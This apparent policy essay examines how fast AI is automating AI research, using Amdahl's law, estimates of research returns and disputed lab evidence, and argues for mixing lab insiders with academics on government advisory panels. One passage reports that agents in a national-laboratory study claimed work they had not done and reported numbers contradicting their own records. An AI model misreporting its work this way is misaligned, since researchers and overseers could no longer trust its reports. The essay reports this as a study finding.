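Amdahl's law comes from computer science. It describes how speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. The formula is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, s is how many times faster AI does that share, and S is the speed-up of the whole process.

Suppose AI works 50 times as fast as people. If it does 80% of the work, the whole process goes about 4.6 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.216). If it does 95%, the figure is about 14.5 (1 ÷ 0.069). Making the AI infinitely fast would raise these figures only to 5 and 20. Once AI is fast, the share of work left to people matters much more than any further gain in speed.

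Two researchers could therefore agree that AI does half the work today but forecast speed-ups that differ by a factor of three, because one expects automation to stop at 80% and the other at 95%. A third researcher who expects it to reach 100% would forecast a 50-fold speed-up. They disagree about the last and hardest tasks, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, and today's coding statistics provide little evidence about those tasks.

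The same calculation can include the expanding pie. If 95% of 100 hours of work is automated, people spend 5 hours on their share and AI spends 1.9 hours on the rest, for a total of 6.9 hours and a speed-up of 14.5 times. If researchers then discover 10 hours of new work that only people can do, the total rises to 16.9 hours and the speed-up falls to 5.9 times.

Nathan Lambert reasons similarly in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He expects AI to become far better than people at completing coding tasks and finding bugs, but expects software development to remain under largely the same constraints.

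Amdahl's law may underestimate the speedup from automation, because it treats the mix of tasks as fixed. A lab with abundant AI labour could reorganise its research to need fewer slow steps, for instance by testing many more ideas instead of having senior staff choose carefully among them. This would work only if the lab had enough computing power to run the tests.

### Returns to research effort

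Amdahl's law shows how much a given amount of automation speeds up research, but not whether progress would keep accelerating after AI had automated everything. That depends on the returns to research effort, which economists call r. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain that r is 1 if doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software, and 2 if doubling effort quadruples the efficiency.

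After full automation, the AI systems are the researchers. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The next doubling is harder because researchers have already made the easier discoveries, but twice as many researchers are now working on it. If r is above 1, the larger workforce outweighs the added difficulty, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

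Chan and colleagues express this as an equation for the growth rate of software quality, A:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

In this equation, λ measures how much extra researchers speed up discovery, β measures how quickly discoveries become harder to make, and c is a constant. The growth rate rises over time if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, based on historical data, were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Chan and colleagues averaged the underlying figures and got 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At those values, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

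An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, similarly found that AI software had probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it had been growing.

The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, which is a poor proxy because it misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, such as a technique from computer vision that language models now use.

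### Bottlenecks that could prevent an explosion

Computing power is probably the most serious obstacle. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and if the number of chips stays the same, a growing AI workforce has to share them. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of effective research input. They wrote that under a standard economic formula, this cuts their estimates of r by a factor of three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become about 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

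How seriously to take this correction depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments must grow in proportion, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, an explosion remains possible. The evidence on whether small experiments are enough is mixed.

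A bottleneck can also leave room for dramatic change. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At that limit, a year of progress would still take about 12 days.

Historical estimates of r may also be too high because they come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. Some inventions, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, bring large gains only at large scale. Some of the gains counted as software progress may therefore have depended on having more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

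Data and time are also obstacles. Internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Models can learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. A large training run can take three months or more, and some discoveries have to come one after another, however many researchers there are.

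In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that bottlenecks from tasks AI can't do would not prevent explosive growth if automation advanced fast enough. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a "singularity" within six years. These results don't show that automation will be that fast.

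### How close is the threshold?

Nine economists, most of them at universities, tried to work out how close AI research is to "self-sustaining acceleration" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). At that point, AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or computing power. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

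The actual productivity gain per point so far seems to be about 9%. Anthropic's best model had gained 16 points since February 2025, and staff said that AI made them four times as productive (9% compounded over 16 points is about a fourfold increase). The economists think the staff estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been increasing.

The 15% threshold is based on an r of 1. If r were 1.4, close to the average that Chan and colleagues used, the threshold would fall to about 11%. If r were 0.5, which is in the range that Ho and Whitfill's correction gives, it would be about 31%. An optimist and a sceptic could therefore both accept the 9% figure but disagree about how far away the threshold is.

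### Can new evidence settle it?

Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to settle the disagreement with evidence in advance, because each camp can explain away results it did not expect. In 2025, for example, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that models would soon catch up. Similarly, when AI automates a new task, sceptics can reply that the task was unusually easy to define and check.

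Much of the evidence since then has also failed to settle the disagreement. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This rules out the view that AI can't do most of the coding, but sceptics can still say that AI does well at coding because code is easy to check.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because recent training had not focused on the kind of task it covers. A sceptic might conclude that AI improves mainly at what companies train it to do, while an optimist might conclude that companies only need to train it on more things.

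Imprecise measurements make it easier to dismiss unwelcome results. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart's estimate for one Claude model was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most real work.

OpenAI's disclosures have had a similarly mixed reception. *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows how well OpenAI's base models predict text they haven't seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi sees the figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating, though he notes that they don't capture improvements from later training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve results from how OpenAI measured it.

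In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used other data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the well-known rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027* had implied.

Naam could make the comparison because *AI 2027* gave dates and numbers. The people who expected little acceleration at Anthropic this year also made a prediction that others could check, and it was wrong. Evidence has therefore refuted specific predictions on both sides, though Toner and colleagues are right that it rarely refutes a broad outlook such as "progress will level off".

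Many people in both groups expected research judgement to be harder to automate than coding. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions. Its 2025 models did better 50% of the time, and a model from April 2026 did better 64% of the time. This is evidence against the view that AI would stall at judgement, though inventing a new approach requires much more than choosing the next step.

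A real acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until it reaches a natural limit. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. The twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic could be a spurt or the start of an explosion. By Amdahl's law, AI would also produce about a twofold acceleration if it did half the work 50 times as fast. Distinguishing a spurt from an explosion would require evidence about bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of those, according to thezvi.

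### Facts, models and values

Some of the disagreement is about facts that labs could publish now. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues list this breakdown among the figures they most need. Publishing it would improve estimates of r and might change some people's views on both sides.

Disagreements about models are harder to resolve because they concern conditions that don't exist yet. Economists developed the equation behind r for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds when the workforce grows a hundredfold. Ho and Whitfill want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much a shortage slows them down. They doubt the experiments would settle the debate, partly because some would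 need as much computing power as training a leading model.

Participants in the CSET workshop also disagreed about whether an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Some thought it obviously would, while others thought it would need costly new data for each field. If the second group is right, automation inside the labs would affect the rest of the world only after a delay, which would give governments more time to respond.

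Values also matter, because people who agree on the chance of an intelligence explosion can still disagree about what to do. One insider told Field and colleagues that acting on a fixed threshold too early could do harm by "banning future progress". Someone who gives more weight to losing control of AI would accept more false alarms.

People who disagree about the odds can also support the same policy. Suppose a precaution would reliably prevent a disaster whose harm would be more than 20 times what the precaution costs. Someone who thinks the disaster has a 5% chance and someone who thinks it has a 50% chance should both support the precaution. This may be why the workshop participants broadly agreed that governments should start preparing for an intelligence explosion, even though they disagreed widely about how likely one was.

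## What goes wrong when policy hears only one of them?

A government that has decided to prepare needs a good estimate of how fast AI research automation is advancing so it can choose how much to spend and how soon. Asking more experts improves an estimate only if the experts make different mistakes. Twenty insiders may look at the same internal charts, talk to the same colleagues and own similar shares. If one is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

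### What a mixed panel adds

Statisticians measure this overlap as a correlation. At 0, one expert's error tells you nothing about another's, and at 1, the errors move in lockstep. If n equally accurate experts have errors that correlate at ρ, the average of their estimates is as reliable as the average of this many experts with unrelated errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If insiders' errors correlate at 0.5, twenty insiders are worth 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9 independent experts. Inviting more hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.

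A mixed panel would replace ten of the insiders with academics, whose errors in this example also correlate at 0.5 with each other but at only 0.1 with insiders' errors. If a single expert's error has a variance of 1, the average error of ten people from one group has a variance of 0.55, and the average across both groups has a variance of (0.55 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or 0.325. The mixed panel is therefore equivalent to about 3.1 independent experts (1 ÷ 0.325).

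| Panel | Worth in independent experts |
|---|---|
| 1 insider and 1 academic | 1.8 |
| 20 insiders | 1.9 |
| 2 insiders and 2 academics | 2.4 |
| 10 insiders and 10 academics | 3.1 |
| Unlimited numbers of both | 3.3 |

On these assumptions, a panel of four people from two groups does better than twenty people from one.

The correlations are invented for illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for forecasts of AI research automation. If errors correlated as strongly between the groups as within them, mixing the groups would not help. The expert groups in the LEAP forecasting panel made largely similar predictions, which suggests that a correlation of 0.1 between groups may be too low. The calculation also assumes that academics are as accurate as insiders, which is doubtful because insiders see so much more. But the mixed panel would still beat twenty insiders unless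 academics' typical error was more than about 1.5 times insiders'.

Mixing insiders and academics can't remove a bias that both groups share. Suppose experts are forecasting a date, their individual forecasts scatter by about four years, and everyone tends to guess three years too late. Twenty insiders would typically miss by 4.2 years and the mixed panel by 3.8, and adding more experts would never bring the typical error below three. The mixed panel would halve the bias if only the insiders had it, and would cancel it if academics had an equal bias in the opposite direction.

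LEAP's forecasts for hard programming problems, which were too low despite the panel's mixed membership, show that shared errors do happen.

### What companies leave out

A company can mislead a government by choosing which facts to publish. In 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety report it had promised. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would not say directly whether it had given the model to American or British government evaluators.

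Google DeepMind also restricted publication of its research. El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica, draws on seven current and former researchers who described tougher internal reviews and a six-month hold on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The lab also reportedly stopped a paper suggesting that Gemini was less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. An official who relied on DeepMind's published research would not have known the result existed.

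Companies publish more now, but a long report can still be one-sided. Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has 217 pages. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi welcomed the detail but found that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead.

Companies also tell different audiences different things. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not mention this in the 81-page system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks. A regulator who read only the safety documents would have missed a direct example of AI research automation.

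Some companies disclose far less than these. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded nine companies on information sharing. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−, and Meta got a D+. The other five, including xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or D−. The labs that governments hear most about are therefore a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

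Commercial pressure can push lab insiders' claims in opposite directions. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day over investors' fears about its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. An executive with investors to reassure has a reason to stress that AI is speeding up the company's research, but also a reason to play this down in a safety report, because rapid acceleration could lead to demands for new safeguards or regulation.

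### Research on regulatory capture

In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry shapes AI policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews, and advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13. The capture of academics came up in ten, and information management in nine. The interviews show which channels worried experts, but not how often companies succeed in using them.

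Labs partly set the agenda on research automation because they choose what to measure. Anthropic publishes the share of work that Claude leads, and OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates, so public debate tends to be about those numbers. Economists have asked for a breakdown of research spending, but no lab has released one, so it gets much less attention.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the comments that people and organisations send to US federal agencies about proposed rules. The aim was to test for "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

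The team collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. After they removed very short comments, mass campaigns and duplicates, 2,664 remained. They then used AI models to extract each cited source and sorted the commenters into six types, including businesses, universities and civil society groups.

Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. All the groups often cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of the self-citations. Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone gave little evidence of information capture.

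This is good evidence that companies do not flood this channel with citations, but much weaker evidence about private meetings or information that needs no citation. A lab that tells an agency how its own engineers work may cite nothing and still be the only possible source. The study also measured what commenters supplied but did not trace whether it changed the rules.

Earlier studies of American rulemaking differ on whether comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that when agencies mentioned a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love's explanation was that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their decisions in court.

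A rule that suits an industry may be the right rule, so it doesn't prove capture. Governments should worry more about being unable to tell whether the industry is right. If labs supply both the evidence about automation and the people who interpret it, nobody else involved can show that the evidence supports a different policy.

### Google's two accounts of its own progress

Company statements can also conflict with each other. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported, as a main finding, "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. In an interview about six weeks later, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).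 A minister who heard only one of these statements might decide to wait or to hurry, depending on which one it was.

The October finding is weaker than it sounds. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that Google surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists and tracked an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, compared with 0.091 before. This increase of about 30% was not statistically significant, so it could have been chance. But failing to detect an acceleration in about half a year of data doesn't show that there was none.

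The November claim is also weaker than it sounds. "Major factor" is the newspaper's paraphrase. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu attributed the progress only partly to self-improvement, and that the interview included no figure for how much it contributed. Xataka added that he also credited research bets from six or seven months earlier and insisted there had been no big sudden change.

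The statements are also about different questions. Google's report was about whether the whole research process was running faster, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining what had contributed to better models and quicker releases. AI could do a lot of useful work while overall progress stayed on trend, for instance if discoveries were also becoming harder to make. He seems to have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI helping scientists build its successors, the looser of the two common meanings. He also spoke after Google had released newer models than the one in the October report.

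In October, Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power, not to acceleration by AI. In November, however, Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the leap in all four Gemini 4 models, including Argon, according to Xataka. The two accounts could be compatible if AI's contribution was real but small. To find out, an official could ask for an estimate of how much later Argon would have arrived without AI's help, which neither statement includes.

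Others at Google gave their own accounts. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, CEO Sundar Pichai said "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI", but also said that self-improvement loops were already running in parts of model development. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reported that AI agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and choose experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab has not said how much of the budget they control.

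No single witness could have given a government "the Google view", let alone the industry's. Hearing several insiders would have exposed the conflict, but someone with no stake in Google could still have helped by explaining that "not significant" and "none" are different findings.

### What academics can and can't test

Academics usually test models that anyone can buy, and by the time they publish, the labs have newer ones. Academics also have to guess which skills matter most inside a lab. The "shadow evaluations" by Kirgis and colleagues show both how much good outside research can reveal and what its limits are.

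The Princeton-led team tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, where answers can't be scored automatically. They gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers or looked them up. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same problems, so they could judge the results in depth.

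The first paper, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the structure of the "personas" language models adopt and how far people can control them. The second, from the University of Toronto, was about detecting when new data differ from the data used to train a model for tables and spreadsheets. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors wrote the question without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

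They rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, with human help only for logistics and one software bug. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction, and they finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

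Before the experiments, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted how the agents would do. They gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. These AI researchers had underestimated AI at engineering, the kind of work that labs say they have automated most.

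The study graded only two papers, and the graders were coauthors of the study who knew that an AI had written the papers. These are real weaknesses, but the papers were poor enough that blind reviewers would probably have rejected them too. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

The verdicts' implications for the labs are harder to work out. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores, which agents already do well. Insiders could answer this, unlike most academics. If the work is mostly raising scores, two rejected papers are weak evidence of how fast a lab can go.

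### Newer tests of research judgement

The shadow evaluations used models available in June 2026. In October, Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, which tests whether models choose good experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. By this measure, models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months.

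The result weakens any broad claim that AI lacks research judgement. It doesn't overturn the verdicts on the two papers, because it takes more than choosing the next experiment well to decide whether a question is worth pursuing, when to abandon an approach and whether the evidence is good enough to publish. But if efficiency doubles every three months, a test of June's models is two doublings out of date by December. A government that relied only on academics would tend to get careful answers about models that labs no longer used.

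Other results support the sceptics. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories gave nine frontier agents unpublished ideas for following up earlier papers, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Each agent wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed a further integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant sign of this in their runs. Research in these fields may differ a lot from AI research, so the failures are only indirect evidence about frontier labs.

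Companies produce evidence for the sceptical side too. In Anthropic's TASTE test, a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The company estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Its Fable 5 model scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. An academic and an insider could each make a one-sided case from these results, and an official who heard only one of them might never learn about the rest.

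### Academics with company ties

Academics add less to a panel if they depend on the same companies as the insiders. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that AI companies concentrate control over data and computing power, fund academic research and sponsor academic events. An academic who needs a lab's money or computing credits has a reason not to offend it, even if nobody at the lab asks for anything.

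Academics who also hold industry posts, such as Anton Korinek and Dawn Song, have a more direct tie to companies. Their knowledge of both academia and industry is valuable, but an official would be wrong to count them as independent academics. There seems to be no current count of how many AI academics hold such posts or take company money.

By the earlier calculation, if these ties raised the correlation between academics' errors and insiders' errors from 0.1 to 0.4, ten academics and ten insiders would be worth 2.1 independent experts instead of 3.1. Most of the benefit of mixing the two groups would disappear, although the list of participants would look just as balanced.

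### What drug committees show about financial ties

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long faced a similar problem, because the doctors who know most about a new drug have often worked with its maker. The agency asks committees of outside experts to vote on drugs. Unlike in AI policy, researchers therefore have a record of how people with and without company ties voted on the same questions.

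In a 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed votes by nearly 1,400 committee members from 1997 to 2011. Members with no financial ties had about a 52% chance of voting in the drug maker's favour. The chance was about 63% for members with ties only to that company, and about 84% for those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such tendency.

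A small lean toward one side matters more when every member shares it. If eleven members vote independently, each with a 52% chance of supporting the company, the company wins a majority about 55% of the time. This rises to about 61% if two members have the tie and therefore a 63% chance of supporting the company, and to about 82% if all eleven do. Real members influence each other, so these figures are only a guide.

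The study doesn't prove that money changed anyone's vote, because companies may hire experts who already think well of their products. Either way, skewed votes are a problem for someone choosing a panel. The comparison also suggests that an employee with shares in one lab deserves more caution than a professor with small grants from several, though drug approval is very different from forecasting AI.

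Ties can also be indirect. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied how often these representatives on FDA committees were active in groups that drug companies fund. They note that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to conflicts of interest among its scientists. A professor at a company-funded institute is in much the same position, even with no personal payment to declare.

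Advice is also only one influence on the outcome. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA usually followed its advisers, but when it disagreed with them, it tended to favour approval more than they did. It also consulted committees less often over time. An independent panel on AI would protect the public only if officials kept consulting it and took its advice into account.

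### The case for excluding one group

A government could reasonably keep lab staff out of its deliberations. It needs facts from labs, and it could require companies to supply those in writing, with penalties for false statements. Testimony would also give people whose wealth depends on the outcome a chance to persuade officials. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to dominant technology companies, which "are not disinterested". Honest insiders may be no safer to rely on, because they can absorb an employer's outlook without noticing, and confidentiality can stop them from correcting a misleading picture.

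Compulsory reporting would help a lot, but someone has to know which records to demand and what they mean. Google's index of 92 tests is hard to interpret without knowing how staff chose the tests and why they split the data at April 1. Excluding insiders wouldn't end the labs' influence either, because the labs would still have lobbyists and private meetings, where no academic could respond to them. The argument is a good reason to deny insiders a vote and to require conflict-of-interest rules and outside checks before accepting their evidence, but it doesn't justify refusing to question them.

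The main argument against relying on academics is that their advice may be out of date. If AI research could accelerate sharply within months, advice about last summer's models might be worse than none, because it could falsely reassure people. Without inside access, academics can't see unreleased models, so on the most urgent questions they are interpreting public documents that officials could read for themselves. Some of them underestimated how soon AI would do the engineering. Those who get inside access usually get it from the companies, so they may add neither knowledge nor independence.

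Some of these weaknesses come from lack of access, which governments and labs could change. The shadow evaluations would work just as well on an unreleased model if a lab allowed it. Academics can also be useful without being good forecasters, by designing tests that no company has a reason to run or by noticing that a 30% speed-up has been described as "no significant acceleration". Leaving academics out would make sense if their errors were much larger than insiders', or if company ties had made the two groups' errors nearly the same. Nobody has measured either, but a government could start to find out by recording forecasts from both groups now and checking them a year later.

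## Who is consulted now?

The US government mostly deals with AI companies directly. The European Union lets companies comment on rules that independent experts draft, but bars company staff from its scientific panel. The United Kingdom relies more on researchers it employs. Of the main bodies and processes, only the drafting of the EU's code of practice clearly covered AI research automation by name.

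| Body or process | Who chooses the people | Who takes part | Power | AI research automation in remit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord with AI companies | Companies pick their own auditors | The president and six companies | No legal force | Not named |
| Super Intelligence Force (US task force) | The president | Officials and two outside participants | Recommends policy | Not named |
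| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | The president | First 13 members: 12 from business, 1 from a university | Advises | Not named |
| US congressional hearings | Committees | Varies | Witnesses answer but don't vote | If a committee asks |
| US government testing centre (CAISSI) | Commerce Department | Government staff | Tests models by agreement | Possibly, as a capability |
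| EU code of practice (2025) | EU's AI Office | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, about 1,000 commenters | Chairs wrote a voluntary code | Yes |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Up to 60 experts independent of AI providers | Issues formal alerts | Not named |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Government staff, some from labs and universities | Tests models by agreement | Partly, through work on loss of control |
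| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly | 40 individuals | Publishes assessments | Not named |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | UK government chose the chair | 93 named contributors | Summarises evidence | Partly, through work on loss of control |

### Where companies negotiate with the government

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), have an internal team test those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results.

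The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into other systems as risks, but not AI research automation. A company could track automation as part of monitoring capabilities, but an auditor could approve every control without learning how much of the company's research is done by AI.

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance, and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

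On December 3, officials and the six companies set the first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

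Hiring an auditor in four weeks may be easier than finding metrics for the auditor to use. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's June comment on a proposed federal framework, warned that neither metrics for recursive self-improvement nor a system of certified assessors existed yet.

Critics object mainly to the companies' control over the process. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

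Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* quotes an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the approach, saying that people at the labs "have to accept responsibility". Scott Kupor, a senior official working on AI, said the government would not simply take companies' word. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action.

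For now, Wheeler's objection is stronger, because the government hasn't explained who would do the verifying or what they could inspect. The accord could still improve matters at some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), so the biggest change may come at companies such as Meta and xAI, which got low grades for information sharing from the Future of Life Institute.

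The choice of auditor is also political. Eastland reports that Trump officials distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. If companies avoid these evaluators to please officials, they may pass over some of the people with the most relevant experience.

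Companies also helped shape the government's framework for testing models before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). The White House then decided not to publish the framework. Only selected companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

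Five Democratic senators asked for more information about what they called the administration's "unpredictable approach". Smaller labs were unhappy too, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A White House official replied that the government was working with "many more" companies than the three that had sent edits.

That reply partly answers the complaint about favouring large labs, but it doesn't help academics, who can't point out gaps in a document they can't read. Keeping individual test questions secret makes sense because developers could train their models to pass them. But that is a reason to hide the questions from the companies, which have seen the framework, rather than from academics, who haven't.

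At the December 3 meeting, officials and companies also restated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The assessment may well be right, but no independent cryptographer appears in published accounts of the meeting.

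### Company heads as advisers

Kupor is a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Its members are officials, including the vice-president and the defence secretary. The two outside participants listed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, venture capitalist David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, are not AI researchers.

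The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to complete its work. It asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The council could choose to cover AI research automation under the third area.

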